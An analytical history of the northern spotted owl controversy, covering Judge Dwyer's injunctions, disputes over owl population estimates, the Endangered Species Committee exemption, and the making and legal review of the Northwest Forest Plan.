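In March 1989, William Dwyer, a federal judge in Seattle whom President Reagan had appointed two years earlier, blocked the Forest Service's timber sales. Sowards writes in *How a Threatened Owl and a Judge Forced Federal Agencies to Follow the Law* that Dwyer lifted that order when Congress passed Section 318. The rider expired in September 1990, and the case came back to him. By then the government had listed the owl and the Interagency Scientific Committee had published its plan, but the Forest Service had not formally adopted that plan or any other.

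### "Not inconsistent with" the 1990 plan

In Section 318, Congress had told the Forest Service to revise its 1988 owl decision by 30 September 1990, taking the committee's report into account. The Bush administration gave the report to a task force of political appointees under James Moseley, an assistant secretary of agriculture, and asked for cheaper alternatives. Marcot and Thomas write that the task force repeatedly missed deadlines and on 21 September issued a press release instead of a report, announcing that the Forest Service would operate in a "manner not inconsistent with" the committee's strategy.

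The Forest Service issued this as a formal policy on 3 October. It argued that the Endangered Species Act had replaced the viability regulation once the owl was listed, and that following the committee's plan more than satisfied the Act. Dwyer rejected the argument on 7 March 1991, according to Swedlow, who quotes his opinions at length.

One reason was that the Forest Service had skipped the draft and final impact statements and public comment that the National Forest Management Act required before the agency adopted or significantly changed a plan. Dwyer called the committee's report thorough and scientifically credible, but wrote that an agency "cannot substitute its announced intention to follow a report" for the procedures required by law. The policy's vague wording also left managers to decide for themselves which timber sales were "not inconsistent" with the plan.

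Dwyer also held that the two laws impose different duties. The Endangered Species Act protects a species once it is listed as threatened or endangered, while the viability regulation covers every native vertebrate in a national forest, including those that are doing well. He wrote that the regulation "requires planning for the entire biological community–not for one species alone". The Forest Service's reading would have ended its duty to keep the owl viable once the owl was listed as threatened.

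Swedlow considers this judicial activism. In his view, no agency could have known that it had to manage biological communities until Dwyer created the duty. Sowards thinks Dwyer only pointed out what the law already implied. The regulation's wording supports Dwyer on the main point, because a plan for one bird cannot satisfy a rule that covers all native vertebrates. The phrase "entire biological community" goes beyond that rule because it includes plants and insects, although Congress mentioned the diversity of "plant and animal communities" in the Act.

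Dwyer narrowed the duty in 1992, saying that the Forest Service did not have to study every species but could not adopt an owl plan that it knew or believed would probably wipe out other native vertebrates.

### The ten-day hearing

The Fund asked Dwyer to stop new timber sales in owl habitat until the Forest Service had a lawful plan. The agency wanted to keep selling timber under the committee's rules in the meantime. Timber groups asked for a hearing on the evidence, and Dwyer heard biologists, economists and other witnesses from 30 April to 9 May 1991.

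Eric Forsman testified that he had been dissatisfied with earlier owl plans because of political pressure, which he stressed was "considerable". He said the pressure was for a plan that did the absolute minimum, with little effect on logging and a very low chance of success. Jack Ward Thomas said the administration had appointed a cabinet-level team to review his committee's report and look for something "less dramatic economically and socially". George Leonard, the associate chief of the Forest Service, said the agency's experts had started work on a revised plan in early 1990, but that the secretaries of agriculture and the interior had dropped the effort.

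On 23 May, in *Seattle Audubon Society v. Evans*, Dwyer stopped the sales. He found "a remarkable series of violations of the environmental laws" and blamed "higher authorities in the executive branch" rather than the agencies' scientists and rangers.

Swedlow objects that most of the violations Dwyer listed came from Judge Zilly's cases against the Fish and Wildlife Service, and that the Forest Service had arguably done little worse than miss a deadline. He also says Dwyer contradicted himself by writing that the agency "did not even attempt to comply" with Congress's instruction while quoting Leonard's testimony that the work had begun. Swedlow is right, but Leonard's testimony does not help the administration much, because it means the staff were doing what Congress had asked until their superiors stopped them.

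Swedlow also looks for Dwyer's motives in *The Rights of Nature*, a history of environmental ethics that the judge recommended to him by telephone in 1995. The recommendation came four years after the injunction and is weak evidence of bias. Dwyer had also rejected the Fund's claim that logging owl habitat violated the Migratory Bird Treaty Act, reasoning that Congress had not extended that law to habitat damage.

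### One percent of the remaining habitat

To issue the injunction, Dwyer had to find that logging would probably cause irreparable harm. The Forest Service estimated that sales allowed under the committee's plan would destroy another 66,000 acres of owl habitat over sixteen months, about 1 percent of what remained. Dwyer found a "substantial risk" that this would push the owl "past a population threshold from which it could not recover". He quoted Gordon Orians, the zoologist who had testified in Portland, and added that the Forest Service might decide Orians was mistaken, "but it has not done so yet".

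Losing 1 percent of the old growth could push the owl over an extinction threshold only if it was already very close to one. By Russell Lande's figures it was not close, since loggers would have had to remove 44 percent of the old growth to reach his threshold. By the same figures, removing 1 percent would eventually eliminate about 2 percent of the pairs.

But Lande's threshold was an amount of forest, whereas Dwyer was writing about a number of owls. In Lande's model, even a very small population recovers if there is enough forest, because he assumed that owls have no trouble finding mates. In principle, owls could become so scarce that many of those with territories stay single. Births would then fall, and the population could keep shrinking even with plenty of forest. The passages Swedlow quotes contain no estimate of how few owls it would take for this to happen.

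Dwyer also pointed to cumulative loss, since the 66,000 acres came on top of an estimated 400,000 that loggers had cut while the government was trying to produce an owl plan. If a judge considers each small loss separately, none will seem large enough to stop. But this argument applies to a timber sale of any size, so it cannot show that this particular loss would be disastrous.

Dwyer had a better argument that did not depend on a threshold. He found that logging before there was a plan "would foreclose options that might later prove to have been necessary". The Fish and Wildlife Service had similarly warned in April 1991 that the interim policy would concentrate logging in owl habitat outside the reserves and break up the remaining large blocks. The argument resembles the Dawson panel's case for reserving too much forest rather than too little. Even Swedlow calls it perhaps Dwyer's most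 compelling finding.

A county in northern California asked Dwyer to exempt the region, arguing that owl habitat there grew back in 50 to 80 years, compared with perhaps 150 farther north. Dwyer refused, because the government had listed the owl in California too and the committee had rated its prospects as poor in much of the area. He did not address the county's claim about regrowth, which was relevant to whether the damage there was irreparable.

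### The economic findings

The 66,000 acres were a small share of the owl's habitat but contained most of the timber the Forest Service hoped to sell. Swedlow calculates from Dwyer's figures that the injunction reduced planned sales by 2 to 3 billion board feet over the sixteen months, leaving them 72 to 78 percent below what the committee's plan would have allowed. He complains that Dwyer hid the size of the cut by splitting the figures between fiscal years.

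Dwyer thought the region could cope with the injunction. Buyers still had almost 4.8 billion board feet of uncut timber from earlier sales, which the injunction did not affect. He calculated that this timber and the sales he still allowed would last about nineteen months at the 1990 rate of logging. He also expected higher prices to bring more timber from private land and to keep some logs from being exported. Washington exported about 30 percent of the timber cut there, and Oregon exported 11 percent.

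Dwyer found that wood products provided only about 4 percent of jobs in western Oregon, 2 percent in western Washington and 6 percent in northern California. Over the previous decade, employment in Oregon's wood products industry had fallen by 17 percent while total employment in the state had risen by 23 percent. He accepted an estimate that higher productivity alone would eliminate more than 30,000 jobs over the next twenty years, whether or not anyone protected the owl.

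These figures support his conclusion that the effect on the regional economy would probably be small. They are much less informative about towns that depended on a single mill. Swedlow says Dwyer never really considered employment within the industry. Workers who lost jobs that would have disappeared in fifteen years anyway would still lose the wages they could have earned in that time.

Dwyer's biggest mistake was about timing. He called the economic effects temporary and said the Forest Service had no reason to delay producing a plan. The nineteen months' supply of timber would have run out around the end of 1992, but Dwyer halted sales again that year, and the owl injunctions lasted until 1994.

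### Anderson and Burnham's analysis of marked owls

In September 1991 the Forest Service published a draft plan that favored the committee's strategy. About a month later, it received a draft report by David Anderson and Kenneth Burnham, two Fish and Wildlife Service biologists, suggesting that the owl was declining faster than the committee had thought.

Anderson and Burnham's analysis came out of government-sponsored workshops that aimed to pool the data from every current study of the owl. They combined results from five study areas and estimated that the number of adult females had fallen by an average of 7.5 percent a year over the previous six years. They thought the decline had probably accelerated during that time. At that rate, a population loses 37 percent of its members in six years and halves about every nine.

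Estimates of this kind rely on marked birds. Field crews catch owls, band their legs and search the same area again each year. Crews overlook some living owls, but when an owl is missing one year and found the next, researchers can use the gap to estimate how often crews miss birds that are still there. This correction does not work for an owl that leaves the area for good, because in the data it looks the same as an owl that has died.

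Banding measures the chance that an owl both survives and stays in the study area. Suppose 30 of 100 young owls survive their first year, but 10 of them settle outside the area. The crew can find at most 20 survivors, so the estimated survival rate will be 20 percent instead of 30. The underestimate is worst for young owls because they have to leave home to find a territory.

Industry biologists made this objection at the workshops, then walked out with their data. Anderson and Burnham replied that they had allowed for the problem. In one version of the analysis, they applied the highest juvenile survival rate from any study area to all of the areas. In another, they combined rates from neighbouring areas in the year when the most owls were born. But the highest rate in a set of underestimates may still be too low, and combining neighbouring areas helps only with owls that move between them.

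Their better argument was that, for the population to be stable, true juvenile survival would have to be nearly twice the estimate in two of the areas, and about 1.5, 3.5 and more than 6 times the estimate in the other three. They considered increases this large "unfounded".

### The Scientific Analysis Team's objections

The most detailed criticism came from the government's own scientists. In July 1992 the chief of the Forest Service set up the Scientific Analysis Team under Thomas. Many of its members had also worked on the 1990 plan. The team published its findings in March 1993 in the Forest Service report *Viability assessments and management considerations for species associated with late-successional and old-growth forests*.

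The team cited radio tracking by Forsman in which 22 to 45 percent of young owls appeared to have left the study area. Without transmitters, the researchers would have presumed these birds dead. If the same percentages apply to the young owls that survived, true survival was 1.3 to 1.8 times the banding estimate. That could be enough to cancel the decline in the study area where survival had to be 1.5 times the estimate, and almost enough in the two where it had to be nearly double, but it falls far short in the other two. Emigration could therefore have made the decline look too steep, but it probably does not account for all of it.

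Anderson and Burnham had made no correction for adults that moved away. The team had less evidence that adults moved away, but shared Lande's concern about errors in adult survival. Suppose measured adult survival is 90 percent and lambda is 0.925, a decline of 7.5 percent a year. If 3 percent of surviving adults leave unnoticed each year, true adult survival is about 93 percent, and the equation used earlier gives a decline of about 5 percent a year. About 8 percent would have to leave each year for the decline to disappear.

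The team also thought the estimate of births might be too low. Owls in the eastern Cascades produced nearly twice as many young as the average that Anderson and Burnham reported, although biologists considered the land marginal habitat at best. Birth rates were also fairly high on private land in northwestern California, where the forest was mostly young or of mixed age. The industry biologists took some of the missing evidence with them when they walked out, which may have made the decline look worse. In the example above, doubling the birth rate would raise lambda by a little over 2 percentage points.

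Thomas and his colleagues had a stake in this, since a rapid decline would count against the plan they had helped to write. Even so, the radio tracking was direct evidence that some of the owls presumed dead were alive. It supported the industry's objection, although it came from Forsman, whom the industry had argued with for years.

The team also repeated the 1990 committee's warning that rates measured while loggers were removing habitat could not show whether the population would eventually level off. Orians and two other academic ecologists, Peter Kareiva and Daniel Doak, had nevertheless used the Anderson and Burnham report in court to argue that the owl might already have declined too far to recover. The team wrote that the three seemed unfamiliar with the data and its possible biases.

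One of the three later more or less admitted this to Swedlow. He estimated that they had spent a total of six hours preparing their testimony, because it was easy to cast doubt on the government's plan with theory alone. That much preparation was enough to show that the plan carried a risk the Forest Service ought to discuss, but not enough to support a claim about what the data showed.

### The Endangered Species Committee

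Anderson and Burnham's results also came up in a separate dispute over the Bureau of Land Management's timber. The Bureau had accepted the 1990 plan's large reserves but not its limits on logging between them. In June 1991 the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that 44 of the Bureau's proposed sales in southwestern Oregon would jeopardise the owl, particularly because they would remove forest linking the owls of the Coast Range with those of the Cascades.

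The Bureau of Land Management's proposed timber sales covered 4,570 acres, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), about a fourteenth of the area at issue in Dwyer's court. The Bureau claimed that the sales would create 3,100 jobs, according to Hart's documentary *The God Squad and the Case of the Northern Spotted Owl*, which is based on interviews with officials and witnesses.

The Bureau asked the Endangered Species Committee for an exemption. The committee was known as the God Squad because it could approve a federal project even if it might drive a species to extinction. Congress had created it in 1978, and it had met only twice before. Six senior federal officials and a representative of Oregon had one vote each. An exemption needed five votes and a finding that the sales had no reasonable alternative, that their benefits clearly outweighed those of other options, that they were of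 at least regional importance, and that the Bureau had not already committed itself irreversibly.

In January 1992, lawyers questioned 97 witnesses in Portland. Marcot and Thomas say the Bureau, the timber industry and several Oregon counties challenged the science of the 1990 plan. In Hart's documentary, Barry Noon recalls that after about two hours of cross-examination, lawyers told him to solve algebra problems in front of the judge. He refused, saying he did not do science in front of cameras and lawyers.

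A government lawyer told Hart that he had trouble finding biologists who would testify for the Bureau. One professor told the lawyer that 44 sales would make no detectable difference to the owl's risk of extinction, but backed out when he learned who the client was, and agreed to help only if his name stayed secret. If this secondhand story about an unnamed professor is accurate, an expert who thought the sales carried little risk did not testify before the committee because he opposed logging and feared for his reputation. But his view does not directly contradict that of the scientists who opposed the sales. One of them testified that losses which hardly matter when forest is plentiful can be dangerous once a population is in decline.

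Marcot and Thomas report that the arguments of the environmental groups and the timber industry "completely reverse[d]" in these proceedings. They do not explain how, and they mention it straight after describing the economic evidence in Dwyer's court. The change is clearest in the environmental groups' treatment of the 1990 plan. The Fund argued in Dwyer's court that the plan was too risky to log under, but in Portland it sided with the Fish and Wildlife Service, which was insisting that the Bureau follow the plan.

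The industry probably did not reverse its position completely. Its lawyers had called the committee's plan a façade in 1991, before the industry attacked the science in Portland, although Dwyer wrote that experts on both sides in his court had called the committee's report the first scientifically respectable owl proposal from the executive branch. The Fund's two positions are also compatible, since a plan can be inadequate and still be better than the Bureau's. In each case, both sides used the parts of the science that helped them.

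The committee voted on 14 May 1992, after officials had negotiated until about three that morning because John Knauss, the head of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, had doubts about providing the fifth vote. Knauss brought two statements to the meeting, one for each way he might vote. Manuel Lujan, the interior secretary, proposed exempting 13 sales instead of 44, and the committee approved this five to two. *Industry Wins Round Against Owl*, a trade press report, put the exempted timber at 88 million of the 219 million board feet under consideration. In return, the Bureau had to follow a draft recovery plan that closely resembled the 1990 strategy it had resisted.

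An adviser at the Environmental Protection Agency told Hart that a political appointee had asked an agency ecologist to interpret the numbers so that William Reilly, the agency's head, could vote yes, though both the appointee and the ecologist knew the evidence did not support a yes vote. Reilly voted no.

The Fund challenged the vote over reports that White House staff had lobbied committee members. In February 1993 the Ninth Circuit ordered a hearing into any private contacts in *Portland Audubon Soc. v. Oregon Lands Coalition* (1993). The judges reasoned that secret conversations would effectively nullify the public's right to attend the committee's meetings and see its records, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Spotted Owl Wins Another Round in Court* (1993). The Clinton administration took office before the issue was resolved, and in April the Bureau dropped all 13 sales.

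### The 1992 ruling

Moseley formally adopted the 1990 plan for the national forests on 3 March 1992, this time with an impact statement. The Seattle Audubon Society sued again that month. Dwyer ruled the statement inadequate on 28 May, in *Seattle Audubon Society v. Moseley*, and soon halted timber sales again.

One of Dwyer's reasons was the exemption vote two weeks earlier. The Forest Service had written that it would need to reconsider its assessment of the owl's viability if the Bureau received an exemption, because the 1990 plan was supposed to apply throughout the owl's range, and Dwyer required it to do so.

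Dwyer also faulted the Forest Service's impact statement for its treatment of the Anderson and Burnham report. The agency had dealt with the new studies in one sentence, saying that after a preliminary review, the values used in the 1990 plan had "not changed significantly". Forsman argued that the report should not get undue weight and that some of the data were contradictory. But he also said that all the researchers who had contributed to it were "alarmed", and that the claim that the owl was at or near a fatal threshold "may or may not be true". He recommended going ahead with the plan and monitoring the results. Dwyer replied that Forsman had not explained how anyone could repair the damage if the critics were right.

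In May, Dwyer also cited Forest Service scientists against the agency's plan. Kevin McKelvey and Noon had found with a new model that the shape of the reserves mattered, and Kathy O'Halloran had suggested reassessing the plan's viability rating. Some of the evidence came from testimony to the Endangered Species Committee that had been used against the Bureau's sales in January.

Dwyer held that the National Environmental Policy Act required "a reasoned analysis and response" when qualified experts, including the agency's own, thought new findings meant that the plan needed revision. He did not rule that the population was falling by 7.5 percent a year. His holding is easier to defend than his 1991 finding about a threshold, because it did not require him to decide who was right about the owls. The Scientific Analysis Team's critique was the kind of response he wanted, but the Forest Service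 did not publish it until ten months later.

His third reason was the plan's effect on other species. The Forest Service had acknowledged in its impact statement that the plan had only a "low to medium-low probability" of maintaining viable populations of other wildlife associated with old forests. It listed 32 such species but did not explain how serious the risk was or why it was acceptable. The agency argued that it had been asked for an owl plan and would deal with other species later. Dwyer refused to suspend his order during the appeal and gave the agency eight months to write a new draft.

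The Ninth Circuit upheld Dwyer's ruling in July 1993. Judge Mary Schroeder quoted Anderson and Burnham's statement that the rate of decline "raises serious questions about the adequacy" of the 1990 strategy. She wrote that if the Forest Service thought it did not need to study the matter further, it had to explain why. By then the Scientific Analysis Team had asked for permission to go beyond vertebrates, and had listed 667 species, from fungi and lichens to fish and mammals, as closely associated with old forests.

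## The scientists who wrote the Northwest Forest Plan, 1993 to 1994

In May 1991, the month Judge Dwyer halted the Forest Service's timber sales, two committees of the House of Representatives asked four experts how the government should manage the old forests within the owl's range. They were Jerry Franklin, a forest ecologist at the University of Washington; John Gordon, dean of the forestry school at Yale; Norman Johnson, an economist at Oregon State University; and Jack Ward Thomas, who had led the Interagency Scientific Committee. They became known as the "Gang of Four", a nickname coined by a timber industry spokesperson.

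The committees wanted options for managing the whole old-growth ecosystem, "including, but not confined to, spotted owls", a phrase quoted in *Translating Ecosystem Science into Ecosystem Management and Policy* (Antypas 1998). According to Marcot and Thomas, the panel had to consider every vertebrate closely associated with old forests, as well as at-risk fish stocks. It also had to apply the viability standard to the Bureau of Land Management's forests, although the regulation covered only the Forest Service.

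### Fourteen options and no recommendation

The panel called in several hundred specialists to map the old forests and their species. In October 1991 it presented 14 options, ranging from keeping the agencies' existing plans to protecting all remaining old growth, owl habitat and important fish watersheds. Most options had three versions, which differed in how many large trees, dead trees and fallen logs loggers would have to leave on the land between the reserves. The panel also estimated the timber harvest and jobs under each option.

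The four experts concluded that the remaining old forest could not support both the existing rate of logging and a high chance of survival for its species. They deliberately did not say which option they preferred, leaving Congress to decide how much risk to accept in return for how much timber. Congress never made that decision; at least nine bills were under discussion by June 1992, but none reached a vote in the full House.

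The request for an ecosystem study grew out of earlier research. Franklin belonged to a group of university and Forest Service scientists who worked at the Andrews Experimental Forest, where Forsman had tracked his owls. In the early 1970s many forest researchers concentrated on young stands because they assumed that loggers would eventually cut all the old ones. Franklin's group studied how old growth worked and developed logging methods meant to preserve some of its features. Its members later argued in testimony to Congress that the real issue was the forest rather than the owl.

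Antypas argues that the group built relationships with managers and politicians to turn them into advocates of ecosystem management. He had good access to these scientists but limited independence from them, since Franklin sat on his dissertation committee. If he is right, some of the scientists had spent years encouraging Congress to ask the question it gave them.

### The 1993 assessment team

During the 1992 presidential campaign, Bill Clinton promised a meeting to settle the dispute. On 2 April 1993 he, Vice President Al Gore and several cabinet members spent a day in Portland with loggers, mill owners, environmentalists, scientists and tribal representatives. Clinton then set up three working groups. Thomas led the one responsible for the forests, the Forest Ecosystem Management Assessment Team. It had sixty days to produce a set of options and took about ninety.

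*The World's Largest Ecosystem Management Plan* (Blumm, Brown and Stewart-Fusek, 2022), a largely favourable legal history, describes Clinton's instructions. The plan had to be scientifically sound and legal, protect the long-term health of the forests, take account of the people who depended on them, and provide a "predictable and sustainable" supply of timber. Thomas reported every week to the White House committee that supervised the team.

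Between 600 and 700 people contributed to the work, according to Jackson (1994), the judge in *Northwest Forest Resource Council v. Espy*. They included six subteams and 14 advisory groups on different kinds of plants and animals. The administration published a list of 37 members, among them Franklin and Johnson, so at least three of the four experts from 1991 took part. Five of the 37 were university professors who did not work for the federal government, and their membership later caused legal trouble.

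The team started with 54 alternatives, narrowed them to 35 and then chose ten for full assessment. Dwyer described this process in *Seattle Audubon Soc. v. Lyons* (1994), in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington. The ten options would have placed between 5.4 and 11.4 million acres in reserves for old forest and allowed timber sales of between 100 million and 1.8 billion board feet a year.

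On 1 July 1993, Clinton chose Option 9, which the team had put together near the end of its work. According to Blumm and colleagues, it was the only option that was expected to yield more than a billion board feet a year and appeared to meet the ecological goals.

### Rating a thousand species

The team had to predict how more than 1,000 species would fare under each of the ten options over the next century. Field crews had been banding owls for years, but nobody had comparable records for most of the fungi, lichens, snails and salamanders.

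The team therefore worked mainly from habitat. Marcot and Thomas explain that specialists listed what a species needed, such as a particular tree or a kind of surface to grow on, and used the list to judge the effects of different plans without having to measure birth and death rates first.

An invented example shows how specialists can turn such a judgement into a number. Suppose biologists have found a small salamander species at twelve sites, always under rotting logs in damp old forest. Under one option, eight of the sites would be in reserves. Four specialists study the maps, consider how far a salamander can travel across logged ground, and each divide 100 points among three possible outcomes.

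| Specialist | Stays well distributed | Survives only in scattered patches | Disappears from federal land |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 70 | 25 | 5 |
| C | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| D | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Average | 60 | 30 | 10 |

The government's standard for vertebrates was at least an 80 percent likelihood that a plan would provide habitat for a viable population. If "viable" means well distributed, this option did not meet the standard for the salamander. The specialists might have rated it higher if managers had agreed to search for salamanders before each timber sale and leave the forest around any they found. The final plan included a programme of this kind, called "survey and manage", for rare and little-known species.

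The 60 percent is an average of four opinions. Specialist D may know something about salamanders that the others do not, or may be more pessimistic, and the average does not show which. Asking ten more specialists would not help much if they all relied on the same few field notes.

In December 1993, as part of the environmental review for the plan, researchers combined repeated observations of owls from the banding studies and fitted a population model to them. They estimated lambda, the annual rate of population change, at 0.9548, with a standard error of 0.017, which is a decline of about 4.5 percent a year. Sampling error alone means the decline could plausibly have been anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent a year. Other researchers could repeat the calculation from the same data, and further years of banding could show that it was wrong. Owls that moved away could still bias the estimate,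 as in the 1991 analysis.

The owl estimate also described only what had happened in the study areas in recent years, while the president needed to know what would happen under ten untried policies. Predicting that required assumptions about the future, even for the owl. For the salamander, the only possible forecast was an informed guess.

These guesses are very hard to check. If a species rated at 80 percent disappears, the rating may still have been reasonable. To test the specialists, someone would have to follow many species rated near 80 percent for decades and see whether about four in five did well. Biologists are also least likely to count the species with the poorest data.

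Some choices about little-known species turned out to be too cautious. Swedlow reports that in 2000 the Forest Service removed 72 species from the list of those it had to check for before logging. An agency spokesman said that some had no particular connection to old growth, some did not live in the area the plan covered, and others were common enough not to need protection.

The 80 percent standard was partly a policy choice. If 100 species each had an 80 percent chance of remaining viable, about 20 would not remain viable. Biologists can estimate each species' chance, but they cannot work out from field data whether 20 failures are acceptable.

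The government also paid for a computer simulation of the owl population over 100 years. Marcot and Thomas write in one passage that officials used the results to "select and defend" an option, and in another that officials used them only to test confidence in the plan. The second account fits the dates better, because officials commissioned the simulation while responding to comments on the draft impact statement, which already named Option 9 as the preferred choice.

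### How much land and timber

The secretaries of agriculture and the interior adopted a slightly amended Option 9 on 13 April 1994, and it became known as the Northwest Forest Plan. The table shows areas converted from the hectare figures in Marcot and Thomas. These areas closely match those that Blumm and colleagues take from the government's formal record of decision.

| Type of land | Million acres | Share |
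|---|---|---|
| Late-successional reserves, for old forest and its species | 7.4 | 30% |
| Parks, wilderness and other land already protected by Congress | 7.3 | 30% |
| "Matrix" land, where most logging would take place | 4.0 | 16% |
| Riparian reserves, along streams and rivers | 2.6 | 11% |
| Adaptive management areas, for testing new methods | 1.5 | 6% |
| Land the agencies had already withdrawn from logging | 1.5 | 6% |
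| Managed late-successional areas | 0.1 | under 1% |

The total of about 24.5 million acres includes 2.2 million acres run by the National Park Service. The plan set rules only for the roughly 22.1 million acres managed by the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management.

Swedlow writes that 70 percent of the 24 million acres was "newly set-aside", which is too high. The two main types of new reserve, for old forest and for streams, cover 10 million acres, or 41 percent. Adding the land that Congress had already protected brings the share to 71 percent, so Swedlow may have counted parks and wilderness as new. A better measure of the change for the timber industry is the share of previously unprotected land that the plan put into the two new types of reserve, which was 64 percent of about 15.7 million acres.

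His figure for timber, a 75 percent reduction in federal harvests under the plan, is much more accurate. The agencies expected to sell about 1 billion board feet a year, which they calculated was 73 percent less than the 1980s average. They considered the earlier rate unsustainable, so harvests would presumably have fallen somewhat eventually even without the owl. The plan also allowed sales to resume after the injunctions had stopped most of them.

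Environmental groups thought Option 9 was too lenient because loggers could still cut some old growth in the matrix. The timber industry thought it was far too strict. The two sides challenged it in different courts.

### The advisory committee ruling

The Northwest Forest Resource Council, the timber group that had called Boyce as a witness in Portland, attacked how the team had worked. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires committees that advise the president or a federal agency to have balanced membership and meet in public. A committee is exempt if all its members are full-time federal officers or employees.

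The government's lawyers therefore argued that the five professors counted as federal employees, because they worked for state universities that could have lent them to the government under another law, and because they had averaged more than 40 hours a week on the project. Jackson rejected the argument on 21 March 1994 because nobody had formally assigned the professors to federal duties and they had stayed on their universities' payrolls.

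The lawyers also argued that Congress had been worried about business interests rather than academics. Jackson replied that scholars "have been known to have personal agendas". He thought the team's makeup at least suggested that the vast majority of its members favoured ecosystem management and had little sympathy for the timber industry.

He found ten violations. The team had closed its meetings, published no notice of them, kept no detailed minutes, refused to let volunteers attend or take part, and failed to make its records available. It had no charter or proper authorisation, and it did not follow the rules for reporting on its work and disbanding. Nobody had tried to balance its membership or taken special precautions against the influence of special interests. Thomas's 1990 committee, by contrast, had let outsiders watch it work.

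Jackson still refused to stop the administration from using the team's report. He doubted that a court could forbid a president to act on advice, however irregular its source, and he saw no evidence that the advice would have been different if the team had obeyed the law. But the industry could hardly have produced such evidence, because the meetings had been closed and there were apparently no minutes.

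### Dwyer's 1994 decision

The other challenges went to Dwyer. The Seattle Audubon Society and its allies wanted the agencies to do more analysis, and asked him to block nearly all timber sales in the meantime. The timber industry had filed two suits in Washington, D.C., but the court there sent one to Seattle and put the other on hold. The industry then dropped the transferred case. Dwyer let the government ask for a ruling on the industry's claims anyway, so that he could settle both sides' objections together.

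On 21 December 1994 Judge William Dwyer upheld the plan. He wrote that the question was whether the agencies had stayed within the law, "not whether the court would write the same plan". In 1992 he had faulted the Forest Service for failing to respond to its critics and for putting off the question of other species. This time the agencies had assessed more than 1,000 species, examined the latest data on the owl's decline and received more than 100,000 public comments.

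Dwyer accepted the 80 percent standard, according to Marcot and Thomas. He also ruled that the interior secretary could manage the Bureau of Land Management's forests for viable populations, and that the agencies could protect invertebrates even though the viability regulation mentioned only vertebrates.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington also held that the government had cured the advisory committee violations, partly by releasing the team's documents and inviting public comment. These steps answered the complaint about secrecy well but did less to correct the lack of balance, because the public was commenting on ten options that the team had already chosen. The comments did lead officials to add protection for old forest and to study the effects on several hundred species again.

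Dwyer warned in his ruling that any more logging than the plan allowed would probably be illegal, and that new information about the owl might require the agencies to reduce or end timber sales. An appeals court upheld his decision in 1996. The two agencies managed their forests under the plan until 2016, when the Bureau of Land Management withdrew most of its land from it.

### Did the scientists make the policy?

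Swedlow says that judges and scientists "easily were the most consequential policymakers" in the owl dispute. Jackson's ruling supports him about the scientists. The government had told Jackson that the team provided only a technical assessment, but he found that it "absolutely did render policy advice". The administration had apparently considered only the team's options.

The team's influence came mainly from deciding which options to include. According to Blumm and colleagues, only six of the ten options were expected to protect the species that depended on old growth, and Option 9 was the only one of the six that offered more than a billion board feet of timber a year. By July 1993, it was the only real choice for a president who wanted both that protection and that much timber.

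Clinton himself set the goals for the plan. He asked for one that was legal, protected the forests and still supplied timber, and his staff supervised the work. He could also have picked an option that supplied more timber and asked Congress to change the law.

In 1992, five assistant and deputy assistant secretaries in the Bush administration drafted a plan to protect only half of the owl's old-forest habitat, knowing it would require changes to the Endangered Species Act and the National Forest Management Act. Government scientists who reviewed the draft put the owl's chance of extinction at 50 percent. Congress held no hearings on the plan.

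The scientists had so much influence partly because elected officials had avoided the decision. In 1991 the panel of four gave Congress a range of options, with the timber and jobs each would provide. Congress chose none of them and left in place the laws that Dwyer was enforcing. Somebody then had to write a plan he would accept, and few people outside the agencies and universities could have done it.

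Swedlow's description fits the drafting of the options better than the final choice. The team made value judgements in private when it narrowed 54 alternatives to ten. Even with open meetings and a few members from the timber industry, it would probably have produced large reserves, given what the law required. But the public could at least have seen which alternatives the team rejected and why.

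### Thomas's complaint

Clinton later appointed Thomas chief of the Forest Service, which he led during the plan's first years. In an essay published in 2000, after he had left, Thomas complained that timber sales had fallen by far more than 75 percent. He blamed the strips of protected forest along streams. The plan had started with very wide "super-safe" buffers, which local staff were supposed to replace with more suitable ones after studying each site. They had not done so, and the buffers also cut loggers off from much of the forest between them.

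Stream buffers can block access to more land than they cover. Suppose streams run half a mile apart and each has a 300-foot buffer on both sides. The buffers cover only 23 percent of the land, but if loggers cannot build roads through them, they may also lose access to most of the rest.

Thomas wrote that this was not what his team had proposed under Option 9 or what the plan had "promised". The sales figures support him on the size of the shortfall. From 1995 to 2003 the agencies offered an average of 526 million board feet a year, less than half the 1.1 billion they had aimed for and about 87 percent below the roughly 4 billion of the 1980s. The figures do not show how much of the shortfall the buffers caused, because the agencies also had to survey for rare species before selling timber.

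Blumm and colleagues argue that no promise was broken, because the 1.1 billion board feet was an estimate and the plan guaranteed no minimum harvest. They are right about the law, but Clinton had told mill towns that they would get a predictable supply of timber, and he had chosen Option 9 partly because of that estimate.

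## What later monitoring and barred owl removal showed

Around 1990, most owl biologists expected the population to keep declining for some time. The Interagency Scientific Committee expected its reserves to stop the decline after the population had fallen by about half. Testing those forecasts takes decades of counts. The latest evidence found on the decline dates from June 2013 and includes no results from barred owl removal experiments.

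### The decline after 1990

Zybach (2013), a critic of owl protection, wrote in a regional hunting and fishing magazine that the owl had declined by an estimated 2 to 3 percent a year since its listing. He named no study as the source of this rate. The table shows how much the population would have changed from 1990 to 2013 at this rate and at the rates estimated earlier.

| Estimate | Yearly decline | Share left after 23 years |
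|---|---|---|
| Lande's 1988 paper, if the population was falling | 1% | 79% |
| Zybach | 2 to 3% | 50 to 63% |
| Banding studies, December 1993 | 4.5% | 35% |
| Anderson and Burnham, 1991 | 7.5% | 17% |

If Zybach's rate is right, the owl population fell by 37 to 50 percent, close to the loss the committee had been prepared to accept. But the committee also expected the population to level off, and an average over 23 years cannot show whether the decline was slowing or speeding up.

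Anderson and Burnham's 1991 figure of 7.5 percent a year could still have been correct, because it described the previous six years, when loggers were removing old forest much faster than they did after the injunctions. But the lower rate suggests that projecting their figure into the future would have been far too pessimistic, as the government's own scientists had warned. The 1993 estimate is easier to reconcile with the lower rate, because its margin of error ran from about 1 to 8 percent a year.

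Zybach considered the continuing decline proof that the recovery plans had failed. To show that, he would have needed an estimate of how many owls there would have been without the plans. A population that falls by 2.5 percent a year under protection might have fallen by 5 percent without it.

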